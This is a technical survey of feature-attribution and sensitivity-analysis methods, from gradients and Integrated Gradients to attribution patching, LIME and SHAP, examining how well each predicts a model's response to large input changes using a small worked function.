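# Local and Global Explanations of Model Behavior under Large Input Changes

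## Local and global explanations: the terms and a worked function

Explanation methods for machine learning relate a trained model's output to the parts of its input. People need them because a neural network's calculations are too complex to interpret directly. Often, someone has already received a decision and wants to know what the model would do if the input changed a great deal. For example, if a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant might ask what it would decide if they had double the income and no other debts.

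Two families of methods are relevant to that question. Local attribution gives each feature of one input a score meant to reflect how much that feature mattered to the prediction. Global sensitivity analysis varies all the features together over a stated range and divides the resulting variation in the output among them. Local attribution comes from machine learning, while global sensitivity analysis comes from engineering and environmental science. Researchers in those fields built it to study simulators, programs that imitate a physical system such as a river basin.

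Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, trained a network to count atmospheric rivers, long narrow bands of water vapor, in pieces of simulated weather maps. Each piece is a grid of 192 by 192 points with three quantities at every point (two wind components and the water in the air column), which gives the network 110,592 input numbers. Each of these numbers is a *feature*, a component of the input that an explanation scores. The network returns probabilities for three classes: no river, one river, and two or more. The *output of interest* is the single number someone chooses to explain, such as the probability of "two or more". A *forward pass* is one run of the network on one input. It is the unit for measuring computation, since many explanation methods run the model repeatedly on altered inputs.

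A *baseline* is the reference input, or set of inputs, that stands for a feature being absent. What counts as absent is rarely obvious. Mamalakis and colleagues, for example, rescaled each weather quantity around its average, so a map full of zeros represents average wind and moisture everywhere rather than still, dry air. An *input distribution* gives the probability of drawing each changed input. An *interaction* is an effect of one feature that depends on the value of another.

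### A function small enough to check by hand

Interactions are the main reason why large changes are hard to predict from small ones, and three inputs are enough to show it:

f(x1, x2, x3) = x1 + 4·x2·x3

Each input is uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, meaning that all values in the interval are equally likely, and the three are independent, so the value of one gives no information about the others. That is the whole input distribution. Start at (0, 0, 0), where the output is 0, and move things about:

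| Input (x1, x2, x3) | Output f |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 4 |
| (0, 1, −1) | −4 |

Moving x2 or x3 alone doesn't change the output. Moving both to 1 changes it by 4, four times the most that moving x1 can change it from the same start. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) measures the interaction of two features as their joint effect minus their separate effects. Here that gives 4 − 0 − 0 = 4, so the whole joint effect is interaction.

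The size of the step matters as much as the combination of inputs. Moving x1 by t changes the output by t, while moving x2 and x3 together by t changes it by 4t². At t = 0.1 these changes are 0.1 and 0.04, so x1 appears more important. The changes are equal at t = 0.25, and at t = 1 the change from moving the pair is four times as large.

People make this mistake with real models. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti et al., 2024) gives the example of operational research, the study of how best to allocate tasks and resources. Analysts in that field mostly vary one factor at a time, so they can miss factors that alter the optimal plan only when they change together.

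### Two meanings of "local" and "global"

The terms "local" and "global" conflate two distinctions: how many inputs an explanation covers and how large a change to the input it considers.

More commonly, "local" and "global" refer to how many inputs an explanation covers. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) uses "local" for explaining one specific decision and "global" for understanding the model overall. Mamalakis and colleagues likewise call a method local if it focuses on a single prediction.

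Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, defined the terms differently. They compared five methods that each explain a single input, and classed all five as global because each estimates the effect of a feature against a baseline. They reserved "local" for methods that describe infinitesimally small perturbations around the input. So integrated gradients, which averages the model's rate of change along a path from a baseline to the input, is global for Ancona and colleagues and local for Mamalakis and colleagues. This is a difference in terminology, not a disagreement about what the method computes. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopted the Ancona usage and noted that it differs from another in use. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) used "semi-local"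 for methods that need a reference point.

In sensitivity analysis the two distinctions usually travel together, which may be why the muddle is worse in machine learning. Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues (2021), in *The future of sensitivity analysis*, describe local analysis as an assessment around one "nominal point", and global analysis as an attempt to represent how factors work and interact across the full problem space. Keeping the distinctions apart gives four cases:

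| | Small changes | Large changes |
|---|---|---|
| **One input** | The gradient: the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in each feature | Occlusion: replace a feature with its baseline value and run the model again |
| **A population of inputs** | Gradients at many points, averaged | Sobol indices, which divide the output's variance among the inputs |

The applicant's question belongs in the top right, because it is about large changes to one input. If the applicant names a single alternative, one forward pass answers the question. If the question covers a range of alternatives, someone has to specify an input distribution for them. The tools in the bottom right can then be used, even though the question is still about one loan application.

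Fumagalli and colleagues define the first distinction precisely. For a set S of features, F_S(x) is the model's average output when those features keep their values from input x and all the others take replacement values. A local explanation uses F_S(x) at one input, while a global explanation uses its variance as x ranges over the population. A second global version uses the model's prediction error instead of its output. How far the inputs move depends on the replacement values, not on whether the explanation is local or global. Replacing a feature with a fixed baseline can change an input drastically, and both kinds of explanation may do this.

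As defined at the start, local attribution concerns one input, however large the change, while global sensitivity analysis involves both many inputs and wide ranges.

### Sensitivity and attribution

Even when everyone is explaining the same input, they can confuse *sensitivity* with *attribution*. Sensitivity is how the output responds to a change in a feature, while attribution is how much the feature contributed to the current output. Mamalakis and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function sin(x1) + cos(x2) at the point (0, 0), where the output is 0 + 1 = 1. The rate of change is cos(0) = 1 with respect to x1 and −sin(0) = 0 with respect to x2, so the output is sensitive only to x1 at this point. But the sine term contributes 0 to the output and the cosine term contributes 1, so all the attribution goes to x2. Sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, and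 attribution in units of output.

Ancona and colleagues make the same point with a model that predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. An extra dollar adds more to the final capital if it goes into the second. But for an investor who put $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. The two rankings are opposite, but both are right because they answer different questions. For a network that detects cars, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, put the two questions as "what makes this image more/less a car?" and "what makes this image a car?"

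The scores in the sine and cosine example depend on an unstated baseline. If attribution means the difference from a baseline input, and the baseline is (0, 0) itself, then both features score zero because neither has changed. The score of 1 for x2 requires a baseline such as (0, π/2), where the cosine and the output are both 0. The choice of baseline is easy to overlook when a function is a sum of separate terms, each with an obvious value of its own, but networks can seldom be split up this way.

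Neither number is enough to determine the effect of a large change. Moving x2 from 0 to π lowers the output from 1 to −1, a change of 2, which is more than moving x1 alone can produce from that point. Yet the sensitivity of x2 there is zero. Its attribution is 1, which correctly gives the drop from moving x2 to π/2 but is only half the drop from moving it to π.

### How the two fields grew apart

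Both families trace back to the statistics of experiments. Ronald Fisher formalized experimental design in the 1920s and 1930s, and the factorial designs that spread in the 1950s varied several factors at several levels, which let researchers measure interactions. When computers became widely available for modeling in the 1970s and 1980s, researchers began running these experiments in software. Tarantola and colleagues trace the global idea to the ecologists Holling and Walters, who held in the 1970s that reliable results need "simultaneous variation of the parameters" over a wide range. Ilya Sobol' published his variance-based indices in 1993, and by the end of that decade a community had formed around the word "global". Yet global methods accounted for only roughly a fifth of the 16,513 documents on sensitivity analysis found in a 2023 search.

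Machine learning adopted local methods early. Razavi and colleagues list work from the 1990s that probed neural networks by changing one input at a time or by computing partial derivatives. In 2017 Montavon, Samek and Müller presented "sensitivity analysis" to deep-learning readers as the squared gradient at a single data point. In machine learning, the phrase had come to mean the local practice that proponents of global sensitivity analysis had set out to replace.

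The split exists partly because the two sides have different kinds of data. A simulator normally returns the same output for the same input, its inputs are hypothesized causes, and the user chooses which runs to make. Machine-learning users work with data as they were found, which contain measurement error and whose inputs may not cause the outputs. Razavi and colleagues add that machine learning usually needs very large data sets, which simulator users can seldom collect.

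Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper*, argue that interpretable machine learning is a form of sensitivity analysis and that the two fields should no longer be separate. They describe the whole process as a chain of functions. A learning algorithm takes data and training settings and produces a model. A further function takes the model, some data and the settings of an explanation method and produces an explanation. They say that every interpretation method computes how the output of some function in this chain responds to its inputs, so any method from either field could in principle apply to any of these functions. For instance, one could measure how much an explanation changes when the explanation method's settings change.

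Scholbeck and colleagues' best evidence is a list of ideas that people worked out twice, once in sensitivity analysis and once in machine learning. In 1948 Wassily Hoeffding split a function into a constant, terms in one variable, terms in two variables and so on. The worked function is already in this form, with one single-variable term and one two-variable term. Sensitivity analysts built Sobol indices on that decomposition. Scholbeck and colleagues write that machine learning researchers later redeveloped the approach as partial dependence (the average prediction as one feature moves through its range) and now call the decomposition itself functional ANOVA, often without knowing its history in sensitivity analysis. Ablation analysis, which changes an algorithm's settings step by step and records the performance, closely resembles the old one-factor-at-a-time designs. Shapley values, a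 game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players, entered sensitivity analysis through Art Owen's work on variance, and entered machine learning through methods such as SHAP. Scoring features in groups has only recently become a topic in machine learning, after decades of use on simulators.

This is persuasive as a claim about history, but it is close to true by definition as a claim about what explanations are. Scholbeck and colleagues define sensitivity analysis as the study of how inputs influence outputs, which covers nearly every explanation of a prediction, including attribution. The two investments show why separate terms for attribution and sensitivity are still useful. The argument is more substantial in its practical part, which is that simulator methods such as the Morris method, which screens many inputs with little computation, could be applied to trained models. The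 main obstacle, as Scholbeck and colleagues themselves note, is that features in training data usually vary together. Analysts can often spread simulator runs evenly over a box of input values, but for a trained model large parts of that box are off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data.

They also credit sensitivity analysis with better practices, above all defining the purpose of an analysis before choosing a measure. They complain that in machine learning the method often determines what "importance" means. Razavi and colleagues make the same complaint about sensitivity analysis, their own field, which they call "a paradigm defined largely by method rather than purpose". The hydrologist Hoshin Gupta is an author of both papers.

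Recent work has also brought ideas from machine learning into sensitivity analysis. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) applies a machine-learning tool to global analysis. The tool is a curve that shows how the prediction for one case changes as one feature moves through its range. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) combines global importance scores with explanations of single cases in two simulation studies, on the grounds that global indices give little information about individual cases or the direction of an effect. It treats the two kinds of method as complements suited to different questions.

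## Gradients and integrated gradients under large changes

The input gradient, the output's rate of change with respect to each feature, takes one backward pass to compute. This is a sweep from the output back to the input that costs about as much as one or two forward passes, however many features there are. Multiplying each rate by a proposed change and adding up the products gives a forecast of the new output:

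f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ

Here δ is the list of changes and ∇f(x) is the gradient at the starting input x. The forecast is linear, so doubling the changes doubles the predicted effect. The gap between the forecast and the real output is the Taylor remainder, which for a smooth function is

½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how fast each feature's slope changes as each feature moves. The first term is proportional to the curvature along the step and to the square of the step's length, so making the step ten times as long makes this term a hundred times as large. Φ is the remainder, which shrinks at least as fast as the cube of the length for small steps. If the curvature never exceeds C along the step, the total error is at most ½C times the squared length.

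The example function x1 + 4·x2·x3 has gradient (1, 4·x3, 4·x2), which is (1, 0, 0) at the origin. The linear forecast from there depends only on x1, so it misses the entire change of 4t² when x2 and x3 move together from 0 to t. Adding the Hessian term would make the forecast exact, because the function's third derivatives are zero.

Many networks have almost no curvature in this sense because they consist of ReLU units, which output max(0, z). Such a network is exactly linear within any region of inputs where the same units stay switched on, so the forecast is perfect there and goes wrong only beyond the region's border. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) gives a way to compute a radius around an input within which the derivatives provably stay the same. The forecast can remain useful outside the region, because the gradient may change little from one region to the next.

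### Saturation

A forecast can also fail badly where both the slope and the curvature are small. Classifiers usually turn a raw score z into a probability with a function that flattens near 0 and 1, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose the score is 14x − 7, where x is the only feature, and x equals 1. The probability is 0.999 and the gradient is 0.013, so the linear forecast for x = 0 is 0.986, but the actual probability there is 0.001. The classifier depends only on x, yet its gradient at x = 1 is close to zero because the probability is already near 1. Adding the Hessian term lowers the forecast only to 0.897, and further terms don't help because the Taylor series doesn't converge over a step this long.

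Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give a starker case in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 every derivative is zero, although moving x back to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. They treat this as a violation of the basic requirement that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature should get a nonzero score.

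Explaining the raw score instead of the probability fixes the problem in the sigmoid example, where the score has a slope of 14 everywhere. This does not work in general, because units inside a network also saturate.

### Gradient times input and SmoothGrad

Gradient times input gives feature i the score xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ. In a linear model, this is the feature's exact contribution. In any other model, it is a linear estimate of how much the output would fall if the feature were set to zero, so zero is an implicit baseline. At (1, 1, 1), the worked function outputs 5 and the scores are (1, 4, 4). Each score is correct for zeroing that feature alone, because the function is linear in each feature. But the scores sum to 9, because the scores for x2 and x3 each include the whole interaction.

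SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

(1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

What this adds is a look at the neighborhood. The average estimates the gradient of a blurred version of the model, which helps if the fine wiggles in the original are irrelevant to the question. It reaches out of a flat region only as far as the noise does. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, about 2% of the copies land on the slope when σ is 0.5, and 16% when σ is 1. On the worked function at the origin it returns (1, 0, 0) for any σ, because positive and negative slopes for x2 and x3 cancel. (Squaring the gradients before averaging would prevent that.)

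SmoothGrad also assumes that the noisy copies are reasonable inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) advises keeping them within the valid range of pixel values, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that out-of-range samples contribute up to 12.6% of the smoothed map. The original paper, *SmoothGrad* (2017), claims better "visual coherence", which describes how the map looks rather than how the model would respond to a different input.

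### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by collecting gradients all the way from a baseline x′ to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, integrated gradients are computed by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points on the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplying each feature's average by its distance from its baseline value. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact integral, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the rest, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full change in the output.

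Integrated Gradients scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Their sum therefore gives the exact effect of one large change, returning every feature to its baseline together. Completeness guarantees nothing about changing only some of the features, or about moving features to other values.

For the worked function, the integrated gradients scores at (1, 1, 1) depend strongly on the baseline. With baseline (0, 0, 0), the gradient at a fraction α of the way along the line is (1, 4α, 4α). This averages to (1, 2, 2), which are also the scores because each input moves by 1. With baseline (−1, −1, −1), the slopes of x2 and x3 run from −4 to 4 and average to zero, while x1 moves by 2 at slope 1, so the scores are (2, 0, 0).

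| At (1, 1, 1), where f = 5 | x1 | x2 | x3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Real fall when features go to 0 (singly, then together) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients from (−1, −1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Real fall when features go to −1 (singly, then together) | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

With the second baseline, x2 scores zero even though moving it alone to its baseline value lowers the output from 5 to −3. This is because Integrated Gradients divides up only the output change from moving all inputs together, and moving x2 and x3 together from 1 to −1 leaves their product unchanged.

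Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has an output near zero, such as a black image. For text they use all-zero word vectors, which work well in their tests but correspond to no valid input. Someone interested in a particular alternative could use that as the baseline instead. The loan applicant, for example, could use the version of the application with double the income and no debts. Integrated Gradients would then divide the change in output between income and debt. This is useful, but it gives no new prediction, because two forward passes have already measured the change.

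The straight path is also a choice. Moving x2 first and x3 second from the origin gives attributions of (1, 0, 4), and the reverse order gives (1, 4, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the simplest path and one that treats interchangeable features alike. They also claimed that it is the only such path, but others later found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves uniqueness from other sets of axioms.

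The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over all orders in which the features can be changed. Like Integrated Gradients, it treats interchangeable features equally, but the two methods can still disagree. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1, while the Shapley value gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between them "somewhat subjective". The choice matters to someone changing inputs, because Integrated Gradients gives x2 a score of zero even though setting x2 to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

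### How far the forecasts hold in real networks

*How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026) measures how far the linear forecast holds in image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other models to use. It separates errors in the size of the response from errors in its direction. It also reviews an earlier measure for fully connected networks, the share of a random step over which the real change stays within a factor of two of the forecast.

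*Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) reports that in language models, the linear fit between a neuron's activation and the output probabilities weakens as the activation shifts get larger and as more neurons are shifted at once. The fit is better in larger models, probably because each neuron has less influence.

The most thorough tests come from *attribution patching*, which applies the linear forecast to a language model's internal activations. The exact method, *activation patching*, starts with two prompts, for instance one about Barcelona and one about Beijing. It reruns the model on the first prompt with one component's activation replaced by its value from the second, and records the change in the output of interest. That takes a forward pass for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla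 on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects with two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (a′ − a)·∂M/∂a

Here a and a′ are the component's activations on the two prompts, and M is the output of interest. This is the same prediction as before, with the step being the large change from swapping one activation for the other.

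Kramár and colleagues found two ways in which attribution patching overlooks important components. The first is saturation in attention, the mechanism by which these models move information between words. Attention uses a softmax function to turn scores into weights that add up to 1. When nearly all the weight is on one word, the softmax is flat, so the gradient for the queries and keys that produce the scores is close to zero. The second is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its effect through later layers. When these have opposite signs and nearly cancel, a small error in one of them can make the estimated total far too small. Two of the neurons whose effects were most badly underestimated had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects.

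To correct for saturation, they recompute the attention weights exactly after each swap of a query or key and apply the linear forecast only to the rest of the network. This adds less than two forward passes. To correct for cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. They also swap random subsets of the remaining components to put a statistical bound on what the method may still have missed. In Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, the corrected version found the most important components with less compute than the alternatives they tried. But they tested only the ranking, because they assumed researchers would confirm the top candidates with real swaps. Their results show that attribution patching is good for choosing candidates, but give little evidence about whether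 the predicted amounts are right.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the size of the errors. For the five components with the largest real effects in each test, they calculated the average error as a percentage of the range of real effects. It ran from 7% to 69% over 14 pairs of models and tasks. They then added the Hessian term, which needs one more backward pass. They applied it either in a single step or in five shorter steps along the swap.

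| Model and task | Linear forecast | With curvature, 1 step | With curvature, 5 steps | Integrated Gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, who received the object | 18% | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, who received the object | 20% | 8% | 4% | too costly |
| Pythia-410M, who received the object | 22% | 47% | 18% | 17% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 69% | 66% | 64% | 64% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 61% | 57% | 57% | too costly |

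The third row shows how a Taylor approximation can fail under large changes. The swaps in that model are so large that a correction based on curvature at the starting point overshoots and doubles the error. Splitting the swap into short steps fixes this. The factual-recall rows are harder to explain. By completeness, Integrated Gradients along a single swap must approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, so presumably the output bends too sharply along the path for ten steps to be accurate.

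Zhang and Wang also found that the curvature comes mostly from the rest of the network responding to the swap. This curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by real effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Adding the curvature term moved it up to 12th.

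Another approach, *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), changes the backward pass. It treats attention weights and the scaling factors of normalization layers as constants while computing the coefficients that replace the gradient. Normalization rescales the whole activation, which is known to make the linear estimate inaccurate when the swap is large. Over 100 prompts, *RelP* raised the correlation between estimated and real swap effects from 0.006 to 0.956 for one type of layer output in GPT-2 Large, with no extra computation. Gains on attention outputs were smaller. Correlation measures whether the estimates are in proportion to the real effects, so the amounts could still be off by a constant factor.

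Methods that are better at locating a model's internal circuits aren't always better at predicting the effects of changing single components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses Integrated Gradients to avoid zero gradients when scoring the connections between components, and *EAP-GP* (2025) targets the same problem. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) modifies the gradients of softmax and normalization, and reports state-of-the-art results at locating circuits. But when Zhang and Wang tested this method against actual swaps of single attention heads, it did significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

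Reliability also varies between models that do the same job. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares gradient-based forecasts with the effects of real swaps in two models that steer a robot from camera images and a written instruction. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5. When the instruction's direction was reversed, for example from "left" to "right", the forecast effect for π0.5 was positive but the real effect was negative. A user can't detect this from the gradient alone and has to run some real swaps.

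Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, also use those real swaps to correct the estimates they don't measure. In GPT-2, four components account for 80% of the total error, and the remaining errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign. So they run real swaps on a small representative sample, shift all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error, and use the remaining computing time to check the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to check large estimates. Reusing errors learned on earlier prompts is riskier. It cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but raised it by 52% for one model on another task.

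### Recent refinements for images

Few of the newer methods for image classifiers have been tested so directly. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them with attention. The method writes each layer as an input-dependent matrix applied to the input. The layer's derivative then has two parts, the matrix itself and the way the matrix changes with the input. The method drops the second part, averages the first over small rotations, shifts and noise, and multiplies the result by the input.

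Wróbel and colleagues aim for a stable, fine-grained map without the grid patterns that patches cause. By construction, their map predicts the effects of small changes less well than the gradient does, because the part they drop is a real component of the response. It is less clear whether this is also true for large changes. Dropping that part resembles holding attention weights constant, which brought estimates for language models closer to the effects of real swaps. Wróbel and colleagues judge their maps by stability and spatial precision, so it remains open whether their method has the same benefit.

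Henry, Ruget and colleagues, in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (2026), replace the straight path from a black image to the input. On that path, a classifier often reaches full confidence early, and the rest of the path contributes mostly noise. They see this with raw scores too. Their method has no fixed baseline. It starts at the input image and repeatedly nudges all the pixels in the direction that lowers the model's confidence, until confidence falls below 1%. At each step, it rescales the gradient map so that its sum equals the drop in confidence. It then adds up the maps.

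The scores are therefore complete, but the change they account for is far from those a user would normally ask about, because the path ends at a noisy image that people still recognize and the model does not. The evidence is sharper maps, agreement with expert annotations, and a benchmark that reveals pixels in order of score and tracks how quickly the model's confidence recovers. That benchmark involves large changes to the input, but it tests the order of the scores and not their size.

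Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues, in *Soft Local Completeness* (2025), object to relying on completeness because anyone can rescale a useless map, even a uniform one, until its scores add up correctly. They also ask that, for many random masks that black out patches of the image, the scores of the visible pixels add up to the model's response to the masked image. Their method adjusts an initial map to shrink the squared gaps between those sums and the model's responses, using only forward passes.

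This is the only one of the three refinements that fits its scores to the model's actual response to large changes. The forecasts apply to blacked-out patches and are still sums of separate scores, so they are less accurate when inputs interact. For the worked function at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, no pair of scores for x2 and x3 can fit all three responses, because keeping either input alone gives 0 and keeping both gives 4.

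## Masking, LIME and SHAP under large changes

Many attribution methods need no gradients. They remove parts of the input, run the model on what remains, and combine the outputs into one score per feature. Covert, Lundberg and Lee found 26 such published methods in *Explaining by Removing* (2020). The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model behavior they track, and how they summarize the results. Most networks need a number in every input position, so removal usually means replacing a value with a baseline or with values from other inputs.

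These methods work even where gradients are flat. In the earlier sigmoid example, replacing x = 1 with 0 shows the probability falling from 0.999 to 0.001. The results are hard to summarize, because a model with d features has 2^d possible sets of features to remove and the user wants only d scores.

### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one feature or patch at a time and records how much the output falls. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a version for images, which slides a gray square over the picture to test whether a classifier relies on the object or its surroundings. Each position requires one forward pass. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a 64-pixel square in steps of 8 pixels, which requires 21 × 21 = 441 passes for a 224 × 224 image.

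Each score is exact for the one change it measures, but the scores can mislead when people read them together. For the worked function at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of 0, the scores are 1, 4 and 4, the same as for gradient times input. They sum to 9, although the output is 5.

Masking features one at a time can miss the importance of redundant features. For max(x1, x2) at (1, 1), setting either feature alone to 0 leaves the output at 1, so both score zero, even though setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0.

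A larger patch can fix both errors if it covers the right features. Masking x2 and x3 together gives the correct joint drop of 4. But the user has to know in advance which features to group.

### RISE

RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed, avoids choosing groups by masking at random. It draws a 7 × 7 grid of zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and crops it at a random offset. Multiplying the image by this mask dims some areas to black. After thousands of masks (4,000 for one network and 8,000 for another), the score of a pixel λ is the average output over the masks M that kept it:

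S(λ) = E[f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1]

Here, I is the image and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Petsiuk and colleagues chose coarse grids partly because masking pixels independently can shift the output erratically, as adversarial noise does. In one photograph of sheep, the map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep that the network had misclassified.

If masks keep each feature with probability ½, the RISE scores for the worked function at (1, 1, 1) are (2, 2.5, 2.5). A fourth feature with no effect would score 1.5, the average output over all masks. Only the differences between RISE scores are therefore informative, and the scores themselves are not effect sizes.

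Even the ranking depends on how much the masks remove. If the masks keep each feature with probability p, x1 scores 1 + 4p², while x2 and x3 each score 5p. Below p = ¼, x1 ranks first because the masks rarely keep both x2 and x3.

### LIME

LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for text and images:

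1. Describe the input with on/off features, such as the presence of each word or of each patch of similar pixels.
2. Switch off random subsets, by deleting the words or graying out the patches, and run the model on every altered version.
3. Give each version the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the width of the neighborhood.
4. Fit a linear function to the weighted outputs, using only a limited number of features. Its coefficients are the scores.

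For tables of numbers, LIME draws new feature values instead of switching features off.

For the worked function at the origin, the best linear fit has coefficients (1, 0, 0) at every width when samples are drawn independently and symmetrically around the origin. The coefficients of x2 and x3 are zero because, as with SmoothGrad, their positive and negative effects cancel. A wider neighborhood doesn't help, because no linear function can express a product.

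The fit, however, gets worse as the sampling range widens. If the samples are uniform between −h and h, the linear function explains a share 1/(1 + 16h²/3) of the variance in the output, which is 95% at h = 0.1 and 16% at h = 1. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a strongly nonlinear model may have no faithful linear explanation, and they suggest showing users an estimate of the fit. Here that estimate would be the only warning, since the coefficients stay the same.

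At (1, 1, 1) the width changes the coefficients too. Suppose the samples come from the uniform input distribution and LIME weights them by their closeness to (1, 1, 1). Then x1 always gets 1, while x2 and x3 each get four times the weighted average of the other:

| Width σ | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
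| Very large | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is the correct fit for its own neighborhood, but x1 ranks last in some rows and first in others.

Explanations of real models are also sensitive to the width. *s-LIME* (Gaudel et al., 2022) reports that reducing the width from the default of 0.75 to 0.1 turned the coefficients for a wine classifier to zero, presumably because almost no samples had any weight left. In *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025), halving the width changed the sign of 20% of the coefficients for a random forest trained on German Credit, a data set of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features. Whether an applicant is told that a feature helped or hurt their case could therefore depend on the width, which has no obviously correct value.

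*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows mathematically that such sign changes can occur, and recommends large widths to avoid the range where all coefficients vanish. But larger widths make the explanation less local. In the last row of the table, all samples have equal weight, so the fit would be the same for any input. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) adds that some widths can give an important feature a coefficient of zero, and advises against drawing strong conclusions from the size of the coefficients.

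### SHAP and KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S keep their values from the input and all the others take values from *background data*, usually a sample of training inputs. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

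The sum runs over every set S without feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The last bracket is the change from adding feature i to S. The factor before it is the fraction of all d! orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The scores add up to f(x) − v(∅), the difference between this prediction and the average prediction on the background data.

With the uniform input distribution as background, the values for the worked function at (1, 1, 1) are:

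| Features kept at 1 | v(S) |
|---|---|
| None, x2 only, or x3 only | 0 |
| x1 only, x1 and x2, or x1 and x3 | 1 |
| x2 and x3 | 4 |
| All three | 5 |

Adding x1 always raises v by 1. Adding x2 raises v by 0 if x3 is missing and by 4 if x3 is present. Each case occurs in half the orderings, so x2 scores 2, and so does x3. The SHAP scores are (1, 2, 2), which correctly sum to 5.

At the origin every v(S) is 0, so the SHAP scores are (0, 0, 0), even though the model's slope in x1 is still 1 there. SHAP compares x1 = 0 with the background average for x1, which is also 0. A feature can therefore score zero even when changing it would change the output.

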